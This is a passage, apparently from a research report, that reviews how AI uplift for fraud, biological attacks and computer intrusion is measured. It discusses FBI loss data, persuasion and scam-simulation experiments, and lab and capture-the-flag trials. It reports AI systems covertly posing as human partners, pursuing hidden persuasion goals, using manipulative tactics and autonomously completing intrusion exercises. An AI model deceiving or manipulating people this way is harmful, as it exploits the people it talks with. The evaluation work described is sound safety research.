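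Average losses are hard to measure. If losses are as skewed as in the lognormal model, researchers would need data on about 70,000 victims to estimate the average to within 10%, far more than any experiment could include.

Medians and averages from different agencies may not be comparable either. Fraud.org's *New Report: Top Ten Scams of 2025* gives a median phishing loss of $2,060, higher than the FBI's average of about $1,100, although the median for such skewed losses should be well below the average. The FBI's figure is probably lower because it includes the many people who reported a phishing attempt and lost nothing, while Fraud.org's covers only those who lost money.

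The type of contact matters for the same reason. PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* reports that scammers contacted people most often by text message, but the largest total losses came from social media. In British push payment fraud, about two thirds of cases began online but caused just over 30% of losses. The average loss was therefore more than four times as high in cases that began elsewhere.

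### What an AI label on a loss means

The FBI's figure of $893 million comes from complaints labelled "AI Related", a broad label that applies to any complaint whose information refers to artificial intelligence. IC3, the FBI centre that collects the complaints, explains that such labels are only for tracking and are added after a crime type is chosen, so they do not mark a separate kind of crime. The Consumer Federation of America is therefore probably wrong to say that fraud using AI "added another $6.3 billion", since the labelled losses are already part of the FBI's total.

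The label can include frauds in which AI played no part. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the labelled losses (71%). A victim who invested in a fake company that claimed to trade with AI would mention AI in the complaint, even if a person had written every message. The label also misses victims who did not realise they were dealing with AI.

Investment fraud losses totaled more than $8 billion, of which $632 million was reported as involving AI. The FBI infers from this gap that many victims fail to notice AI. That may be true, but the gap does not show it, because criminals may have committed much of the remaining fraud without AI.

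| Crime type | Labelled complaints | Labelled losses | Share of that crime's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | $10.3 million | 4.8% |

The FBI's breakdown by crime type is also incomplete. Its categories add up to 13,496 complaints and $799 million, compared with totals of 22,364 and $893 million.

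Even a perfect label would not measure uplift. Suppose criminals used AI in every labelled case and it made each scam k times as likely to succeed, without changing how many scams they attempted or how much each victim lost. The share of losses due to AI would then be 1 − 1/k. AI would have caused $298 million of the $893 million in losses if k were 1.5, but $81 million if k were 1.1. Complaint data contain no information about k, because they include only reported scams and have no comparison group of similar scams without AI.

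British news reports make stronger claims with less evidence. City AM attributes the share of push payment fraud that begins online to "scammers using AI", and Tennant writes that criminals' use of AI is driving much of the growth in fraud. Their figures show where frauds began and how much victims lost, but not whether AI or the criminals themselves wrote the messages.

Attributing losses to AI more accurately would require records of which tools the criminals used. When police raid a scam centre, as Indian police did in a joint operation with the FBI in December 2025, they seize devices that might show which scripts and messages came from an AI system. Investigators could then compare the success rates of AI-written and human-written messages from the same group. The comparison would not be randomised, and criminals might save AI for their best or worst targets, but it would measure losses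 rather than clicks.

Trends in total losses are only indirect evidence of AI's effect. Language models are obviously useful to criminals who send false payment requests, yet reported losses to business email compromise were $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025. An increase of 3% in two years makes a very large effect less likely but does not rule one out, because banks and companies may have improved their defences over the same period.

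## Experiments on scam conversations and persuasion

Many of the costliest frauds are conversations that end with the victim sending money, not clicking a link. Instead of counting clicks, researchers who study AI's role in these frauds count replies, ask people how much they trust the other party, or test whether people will do what the other party asks.

### What a reply is worth

In a romance-baiting scam, weeks or months may pass between the victim's first reply and first payment, whereas a phishing victim can click a link and enter a password within seconds. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of them survivors of trafficking, about romance-baiting. Low-level workers contact strangers and build a friendship or romance by text message. Senior staff then take over and steer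 the victim into a cryptocurrency investment fraud, often allowing a small withdrawal before pressing the victim to invest more.

Most people who reply never get that far. In the first few conversations, workers find out about each person's job, family and investment experience. They drop people who have little money, answer rarely or keep expressing doubts.

Unlike a click, a reply takes up the scammer's time. In an invented example, a message brings 100 replies, 4 of them from people who would eventually pay, and the scammers have time for 100 conversations. An AI-written message brings 200 replies, but still only 4 from people who would pay. If the scammers can't tell the repliers apart and pursue 100 at random, they reach an average of 2 payers, so the number of victims halves even though replies have doubled. If AI also conducts the conversations, the scammers can pursue every reply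 and reach all 4.

Some people reply to a scammer to waste the scammer's time. For *Anansi* (2026), researchers posed as victims to study job scams, and none of their replies could have led to a loss. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) analyses 18,648 dialogues in which one language model plays the scammer and another plays the victim. Replies in these dialogues show how a model behaves, but there is no person to deceive.

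AI's largest effect on this kind of fraud may be to let operations handle more victims, which a reply count also doesn't measure. In one operation of about 300 people that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87% of the staff worked on first contact and trust-building. If AI did that work, the same number of senior staff could take on many more victims, even if AI were no more convincing than the workers it replaced. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, since forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model.

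### A week of conversation

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could build trust as well as a person. They recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks for a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer messaged two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each, without knowing that one was an AI. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now old models. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training.

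Of the 32 people who started the main study, 22 finished. They rated the AI partner higher on a trust score that combined several standard questionnaires (P = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust, while the scores for reliability and for trust in online communication did not differ significantly.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI partner succeeded with 46% of volunteers and the human partner with 18% (10 and 4 of the 22).

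Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant, but whether it is depends on how many of the four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI partner's. Every volunteer had both partners, so a suitable test considers only the people who complied with one partner and not the other. The P value is 0.03 if all four installed both apps, 0.07 if three did, and 0.18 if none did. The apps also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, so some volunteers may just have preferred the productivity tool.

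The human baseline was probably weak. The staff chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, and volunteers sent most of their messages to the AI partner. Real operators have months of practice and work under threat of punishment. They also already use AI. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily. Evaluations should therefore measure the uplift from full automation against a person with AI help.

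Installing a free app is also very different from sending money. Gressel and colleagues say that their compliance rates reflect "functional trust rather than predicted financial loss". In the operations they studied, a senior specialist would ask for money after the stage that the experiment imitated. The participants had also agreed at the start to talk every day. Ten of the 32 withdrew for lack of time or interest. A scammer would count them as failures, and doing so lowers the compliance rates to 31% and 13%.

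Trust and compliance at least moved in the same direction, but a single pair of effects can't establish a trial-level association.

### Secrets disclosed over the phone

Voice experiments can record whether people disclose information. For *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* ("vishing" is phishing by voice), Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built an AI caller and tested it on 240 people recruited online. Participants played a secretary at an invented company. Each took three calls, and in one of them the caller tried to get a secret such as a password or the chief executive's phone number.

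In total, 124 participants (52%) disclosed the secret. The rate depended heavily on the instructions:

| What participants were told | Disclosed |
|---|---|
| To be professional | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| That the company had suffered phone scams, and to be careful | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Two other groups received intermediate warnings. The researchers ran the four groups one after another rather than assigning people at random, but the trend is strong. Changing the script moved the disclosure rate by 43 percentage points, so the 52% average mostly reflects how the researchers divided participants among the scripts. The experiment had no human callers, so it doesn't measure uplift either.

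The secrets were fictitious, and participants lost nothing by giving one away. A participant playing a secretary may even seem to play the part badly by refusing to help a caller. Figueiredo and colleagues estimate that a successful attack costs $0.50 to $1.16, but they count an attack as successful if it obtains an invented secret. Of the 116 participants who did not disclose a secret, 48 put the caller off, for example by suggesting a colleague or an email. In a real attack, some of these calls might have led to disclosure later, and others to discovery of the fraud.

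A role-play also starts after many real targets would have dropped out. McKnight's Senior Living, a news site for the senior care industry, describes a 2021 experiment in which researchers impersonated a government agency by letter, email and phone calls from a human caller. Of 644 older adults, 441 did not engage, 97 engaged but voiced doubts, and 106 "converted". Counting everyone who engaged as a victim would have nearly doubled the total. The 106 include people who only responded without scepticism, as well as people who gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. HealthDay's *Experiment Shows Many Seniors Falling Prey to 'Impostor Scams'* (2023) adds that some of those who engaged gave away no personal information.

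Of the people who engaged, 52% converted, which happens to match the overall disclosure rate in the AI role-play. This rate is a better comparison for a role-play than the 16% rate among all targets, because role-play participants had already agreed to take the calls. More recently, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) reported a survey experiment with 4,100 people, which is far larger but shares the limits of other surveys.

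### Real donations

Researchers can measure a costly act without harming anyone if they supply the money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave online participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Each participant first had a text conversation with an AI, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or, in the control group, with an AI on a neutral topic. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

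An earlier experiment in the same series compared how well AI and canvassers from a UK fundraising firm changed opinions about government policies. Both results below are relative to a control group.

| Outcome | Effect of canvassers | Effect of AI | AI as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a policy (0–100 scale) | 6.9 points | 12.8 points | 1.9 |
| Share of the £1 bonus donated | 6.6 points | 21.3 points | 3.2 |

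The opinion results correctly suggested that AI would raise more money, but they understated its relative advantage. The multiple for donations is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 12 (calculated from the published intervals). The two experiments also gave the AI different instructions. For donations, Hackenburg and colleagues used only Claude Opus 4.6, their most persuasive model, and told it to explain what a donation would achieve. We can't tell how much of the larger multiple comes from measuring donations instead of opinions and how much from these changes.

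AI also affected the size of donations more than their number. Compared with the canvassers, it raised the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points and the average gift among donors by 13 pence. A study that counted only donors would have missed much of the difference.

A scammer may not be able to use all of AI's persuasive advantage. In the opinion experiments, AI wrote long messages almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to messages of about 55 words with a delay of a minute and a half, it was no more persuasive than expert debaters. An AI that poses as a human friend needs similar limits, and Gressel and colleagues told theirs to write 10 to 30 words at a time. The donation experiment had no such limits, so it doesn't show how well a disguised AI would raise money.

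The effects also faded. About ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. Fading does not help a victim who has already paid, but it matters for fraud that depends on repeated payments.

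### Whether changed opinions predict actions

Many of the same researchers tested the link between opinions and actions more directly in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). They had 14,779 people in the UK talk with an AI, which urged most of them to sign a real petition. Signing required a person's own name and email address, so signers disclosed real personal data, unlike participants in the phone experiment, whose secrets were invented.

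AI raised the petition-signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, and it also increased support for the petitions. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first study, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

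This is an imprecise test of trial-level association, with 95% intervals from about −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79. Each of the 15 combinations had only about 430 participants, so noise may also have weakened the correlation. The strategies provide clearer evidence. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of the eight strategies at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while a strategy that combined all the others raised it by 23.7 points.

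One reason is that AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who did. Fraud could work similarly. If someone already hopes to get rich from cryptocurrency, a scammer only needs to get them to act, and an opinion scale would not record that effect.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested outcomes closer to investment fraud in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants read cards with one-sided arguments, while others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. In one version, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear.

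Participants could then act on their views. In the finance studies, they received a small bonus (£1 in the UK) and could keep it or stake it on the investment strategy they had just chosen. In the health studies, they could give up part of a bonus for a trial of a food supplement, and in the policy studies they could donate it to a campaign group. The researchers explained afterwards that the funds, supplements and campaign groups were all fictitious.

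| Subject | AI's effect on beliefs, compared with cards | Agreeing to a further step, such as seeing an adviser or signing a petition | Committing money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Larger | No clear difference | More |
| Public policy | Larger | More | No clear difference |
| Health | Mixed | No clear difference | No clear difference |

A study of beliefs alone would have correctly predicted that AI would get people to commit money in finance, but would have wrongly predicted the same for public policy. The willingness to take a further step was no better a guide, because it increased in public policy and the financial commitment increased in finance. Comparisons between countries have the same problem. In the health and policy studies, participants in India strengthened their beliefs less than those elsewhere but were more willing to commit money. (This is a difference between populations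 rather than an effect of AI.)

Counting manipulative tactics would also have been misleading. In the policy studies, the model used them in 30.3% of its responses when the researchers asked it to and in 8.8% when they didn't, but it was about equally effective in both cases.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an eBook to receive for free. A fifth of the books were secretly "sponsored". People chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time when an AI promoted them in conversation, and 22.4% of the time with an ordinary search engine. This is strong evidence that AI can steer a choice between products. It is weaker evidence that AI can persuade people to spend money they would otherwise have kept, because participants paid nothing for the books.

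### Eight weeks or one conversation

Nearly all these experiments paid people to have a conversation and measured the result immediately. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared that design with ordinary use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

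| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points (95% interval) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The participants came from the same pool, so differences between populations can't explain the gap. Part of the explanation is that 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions to bring it up. Velez and colleagues estimate that being in the covert group raised the chance of meeting the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Since

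effect on the whole group = share reached × effect on those reached

the effect on those reached was about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. Lack of exposure therefore accounts for a factor of two, and the open conversation was still about five times as effective.

The covert arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Timing may explain some of the remaining gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while the covert arguments could be weeks old. In a separate test on the same platform, the effect of a conversation about social media fell from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations in three weeks. Measuring the open conversation's effect again later would have made the comparison fairer.

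Dividing the results of scam experiments by ten would be a mistake. A romance scammer writes every day and eventually makes an open request, rather than waiting for a subject to come up. A month of daily attention may also build more trust than any short experiment can. The distinction between reaching people and persuading them does carry over to scams. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) account for both steps, which they call "receive" and "accept", in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Experiments that pay or instruct people to take part guarantee the first step.

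Suppose 46% of people who talk to an AI for a week would do what it asks, but only 1% (an invented figure) of those it contacts would talk for that long. The success rate per contact is then 0.46%. An equally convincing AI that kept 2% of people talking for a week would double that rate, but the result of the week-long experiment would not change.

### From a small payment to a large one

Whether people give up money is a more demanding test than whether they reply or report trust, because they are less likely to give money just out of curiosity or politeness. But the amounts in these experiments are tiny. Hackenburg and colleagues describe their £1 donations as low-stakes, whereas the average investment fraud complaint to the FBI involves more than $100,000.

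The petition experiments offer a little evidence on how the effect changes with the stakes, because the first study randomly varied the bonus between £0.50 and £4. AI increased donations by 8 pence on average, and by 12 pence among people with a bonus of £2 or £4. If the four amounts were equally common, the increase for the smaller bonuses was about 4 pence. The two increases would then be roughly 5% of the average small bonus and 4% of the average large one, so the effect grew almost in proportion to the money available. Extending that pattern to someone's savings would be a guess, because people may easily give up a bonus they did not expect, and may ask for advice before sending a large sum.

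Large losses also build up over many payments. AARP, an American organisation for older people, published an account by Al Levine, who lost $271,000 to a woman calling herself Daisy and a fake trading site. His last payment was $20,000 that he borrowed to increase his supposed profits. When the site showed a balance of $1.3 million but required $216,000 in taxes before he could withdraw anything, he called his nephew, a software engineer, who discovered the fraud. An experiment with a single small payment can at best imitate Levine's first transfer. How much he lost depended on how often he paid again and when someone else looked at the account.

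None of these experiments tests whether AI's effect on a small payment predicts its effect on a fraud loss, and none could ethically do so with participants' own savings. But researchers could test whether AI's effect on a first payment predicts its effect on repeated ones. They could run the DeepMind investment task over several weeks, using money they supply and a balance that appears to grow, and vary which AI gives the advice. If the versions that raised the first deposit most also raised the total deposited, a single small payment would be a more credible proxy for the early part of a long fraud.

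## Trials of AI help in biology and computer intrusion

Most of the steps in a biological attack or a computer intrusion are tasks for the attacker, whereas most of the steps between a scam message and a loss are decisions by the victim. Researchers therefore test whether AI helps people complete the attacker's tasks. In biology they have used four kinds of test, ordered here from furthest to closest to real harm: knowledge tests, written plans, design work on a computer, and laboratory work on harmless materials.

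### Knowledge tests

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested biology novices on knowledge that could be misused. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The AI models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all from 2025.

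On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, novices averaged 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. Experts without AI scored 22.2%, though they had at most 30 minutes per question. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate across all the tasks, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose by a factor of roughly 3.5, from about 5% to just over 17%.

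The models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. A model's own score is therefore a poor measure of how well a novice can do with its help, even when the task is only to answer questions.

### Written plans

Two studies from early 2024 had experts score plans instead. RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest) asked teams to plan a hypothetical attack, some with one of two language models and the others with only the internet. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans and plans made with the other slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

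OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, with and without GPT-4. On a 10-point scale, AI raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but again neither difference was significant. OpenAI gave its experts a research version of the model that did not refuse dangerous questions, while RAND's teams had to deal with refusals. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than current ones.

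More recent studies of this kind find larger effects. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Transformer's headline goes further than this figure, because writing a feasible protocol is not the same as carrying it out. However, the report also mentions internal studies in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI.

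Anthropic has run a similar trial on virology protocols with its own models. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the results, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures per participant with Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6, and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. No participant produced a complete protocol, even though Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the virology test, more than twice the expert score. A model can therefore far exceed experts at answering questions while the people it helps still write plans that would fail.

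### Design work on a computer

Zhang and colleagues also gave computer-based tasks to 47 people with a scientific or technical background who could program. Each person usually did one task, either with AI or without. AI made the most difference on a task that involved designing DNA fragments, where the average score was 16.7% without AI and 77.8% with it.

On a long virology design problem, however, people with AI scored 53.4% and people without it 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave every participant a published paper containing the key information, so nobody had to search for it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. Uplift will tend to be smaller in studies that give participants the hardest-to-find information.

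### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, from Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The internet-only group could search, watch videos and read forums, but could not ask anyone for help.

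Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials that did not combine into anything dangerous. The AI group had the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

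The primary outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary outcome) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Pipetting | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
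| Molecular cloning | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

(The counts for single tasks are those implied by the published ratios and differences.)

None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059), and people with AI also succeeded at it about six days sooner. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

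The trial had far less statistical power than its designers intended. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. Only nine people across both groups did, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. If 6.6% of people succeed unaided, researchers would need about 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling with the same one-sided test.

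The result for virus production shows how an effect early in the funnel can carry forward. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt it, and AI helped more of them get that far. Among people who had succeeded at cell culture, 26% of the AI group and 21% of the internet group went on to produce the virus, a ratio of 1.23 instead of 1.54. (This comparison is no longer randomised, because AI may have changed who got through.)

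### The same models on tests and in the laboratory

Zhang and colleagues reported the test and design scores, and Hong and colleagues reported the laboratory results. Both studied novices with largely the same generation of models, so we can compare their results.

| Measure | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology test score | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Score for designing DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
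| Score on the long virology problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.92 |
| Success at cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Success at all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

High success rates without AI explain some of the decline. Because 55.3% of people succeeded at cell culture without AI, the ratio could not have exceeded 1.81 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. But this limit can't explain the result for the core tasks, where a fivefold effect would have meant a success rate of about 33%.

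One explanation is that laboratory work requires hands-on skill that text cannot teach. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that incorrect advice was frequent.

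The pattern across tasks suggests that bad advice was at least a large part of the explanation. Researchers had expected cell culture to be hard for novices because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it, and AI seemed to help with it. AI did not help with molecular cloning, where participants needed the models to analyse DNA sequences and recommend the right materials. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they took about as long to request the correct ones. Measuring only the time to the first request would therefore have wrongly suggested that AI helped with this task.

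This distinction affects how long the result will last, because better models might do little about a lack of manual skill but would give better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues contrast a mid-2025 model that recommended the wrong DNA fragments with a 2026 model that recommended the right ones. The trial is therefore weak evidence about current models, even for novices.

It is weaker still for skilled people. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5, another 2026 model, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards. This is the developer's own assessment, not a laboratory trial result, but the Active Site trial does not contradict it, because that trial tested only beginners working alone.

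Participants may also have used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model spot a problem. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation, suggests that trials like this one could underestimate what people will achieve after months of learning. But participants who used AI more were not clearly more successful at cell culture, so more practice may not have helped much.

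### One outcome or several

Active Site's result depends on which outcome we choose. The primary outcome slightly favours the internet group. But Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the count as 16 of 17.) The step results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, and the same people did all the tasks.

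*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, published in December 2025, describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that supports measuring several stages. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. The work took three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

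| Outcome | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every stage on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Passed every stage within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The group with AI did better on all three measures, but the groups were tiny. If AI made no difference, a gap in its favour at least as large as the one for first attempts would appear 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who were stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Two people passed every stage without producing detectable protein, so completing the procedure was an imperfect proxy for making the product.

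Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a single pass-or-fail result leaves out most of what could be learned from such a study. They recommend dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one, and recording the number and type of mistakes in each. This would avoid a problem in the Active Site trial, where only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production. It would also show where AI helps and where it doesn't. In early sessions at Los Alamos, for example, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice told people to press a red button on equipment that had none.

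They also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, since there is no room to find uplift if most of the control group succeeds. The Active Site trial shows a drawback of such hard tasks. Almost everyone failed its core tasks, with or without AI, which left very few successes to compare.

The reason to fix a single outcome in advance is that researchers who measure many things can usually find one that favours their view. Hong and colleagues tested four secondary outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 19% chance of at least one P value below 0.05. The P value for the cell culture result falls below 0.05 when the analysis leaves out the 25 people who missed too many sessions (P = 0.025). Readers could quote either that figure or the primary outcome, depending on whether they wanted to report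 uplift or deny it. The researchers named the primary outcome before the trial began, so they could not have chosen it to suit the data.

Vaccaro and colleagues say registration in advance is essential because uplift studies can influence whether a company releases a model. They also want lenient corrections for multiple tests, because they consider missing a dangerous effect worse than a false alarm. They argue that a non-significant result doesn't establish safety unless the study rules out effects large enough to matter, such as a fivefold improvement. The Active Site trial rules out a fivefold improvement for its primary outcome, since the interval ends at 2.62, but it doesn't rule out a doubling.

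Researchers could satisfy both positions by choosing one graded measure in advance as the primary outcome, such as the furthest step each person reaches. This would use more of the data without letting anyone pick a favourite result afterwards.

What a graded measure can't guarantee is that progress at an early step leads to success at the end. Hong and colleagues also set a milestone for each task:

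| Task | AI's effect on reaching the milestone, in percentage points | AI's effect on success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | +10.8 | +13.6 |
| Molecular cloning | +4.9 | −2.8 |
| Virus production | −0.2 | +6.3 |
| RNA quantification | +9.0 | +3.8 |

The two effects have the same sign in only two of the four tasks. In molecular cloning, 78% of the people in the internet group who reached the milestone went on to succeed, compared with 55% in the AI group. That gap could be due to chance, but it is also what we would expect if AI got people started and then gave them wrong answers. In virus production, more people in the AI group succeeded (14) than reached the milestone (10), so the milestone was not a necessary step toward success. The researchers had lowered the threshold for success after the study, but before they knew who was in which group.

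### Exercises in breaking into computers

For computer intrusion, the equivalent of a laboratory task is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which people break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial using these exercises. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave half of their 157 participants access to AI models between September 2025 and January 2026. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

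The participants attempted three complete chains of attack. On the easiest, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for more technical participants. Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. The estimates of uplift were generally not statistically significant.

As in the biology trial, AI seemed to help most at the beginning. Its effect on novices was strongest for the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and they think AI gave people some basic skills and some motivation to continue.

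Novices who finished an exercise did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this was not significant either. The comparison also includes only people who finished, and AI may have changed who finished. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, which may have reduced the effect. Active Site removed most such obstacles, so its trial comes closer to testing what the models can do, while RAND's comes closer to testing what people could get from the models as sold.

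The result was soon out of date. Four weeks after the original trial, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, in which they ran the same exercises with Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands on a computer instead of only giving advice. Claude Code, using models available in April 2026, solved every exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that required no real knowledge of security, and intervened only when a process got stuck.

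The second study had no novice participants, so it doesn't measure human uplift directly. But when an agent can do the whole task, a beginner mostly needs to install it and tell it what to do. The null result for chatbots is therefore almost no evidence about how much agents help beginners.

Other evidence on beginners conflicts with this. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day contest with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less skilled teams with AI had weaker results. The report doesn't mention random assignment, and teams that chose to use agents may have differed from the rest in many ways, so RAND's trial is better evidence about who benefits from a chatbot.

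Sperisen and colleagues point out that the exercises had no defenders watching the practice systems or trying to stop the attack, and that AI may help defenders too. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimate that the length of security task a model can complete with 80% reliability has doubled every 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth in a year. We can't infer that successful attacks grow at the same rate, because real targets change while the exercises stay the same.

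### Flaws found and flaws exploited

The number of flaws found in real software is a closer measure of harm than a score on an exercise, but it includes flaws found by defenders as well as attackers. In November 2026 the French technology news site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year by the middle of the month, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

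A steady share may sound as if nothing has changed for the people under attack. But

exploited flaws = recorded flaws × share exploited

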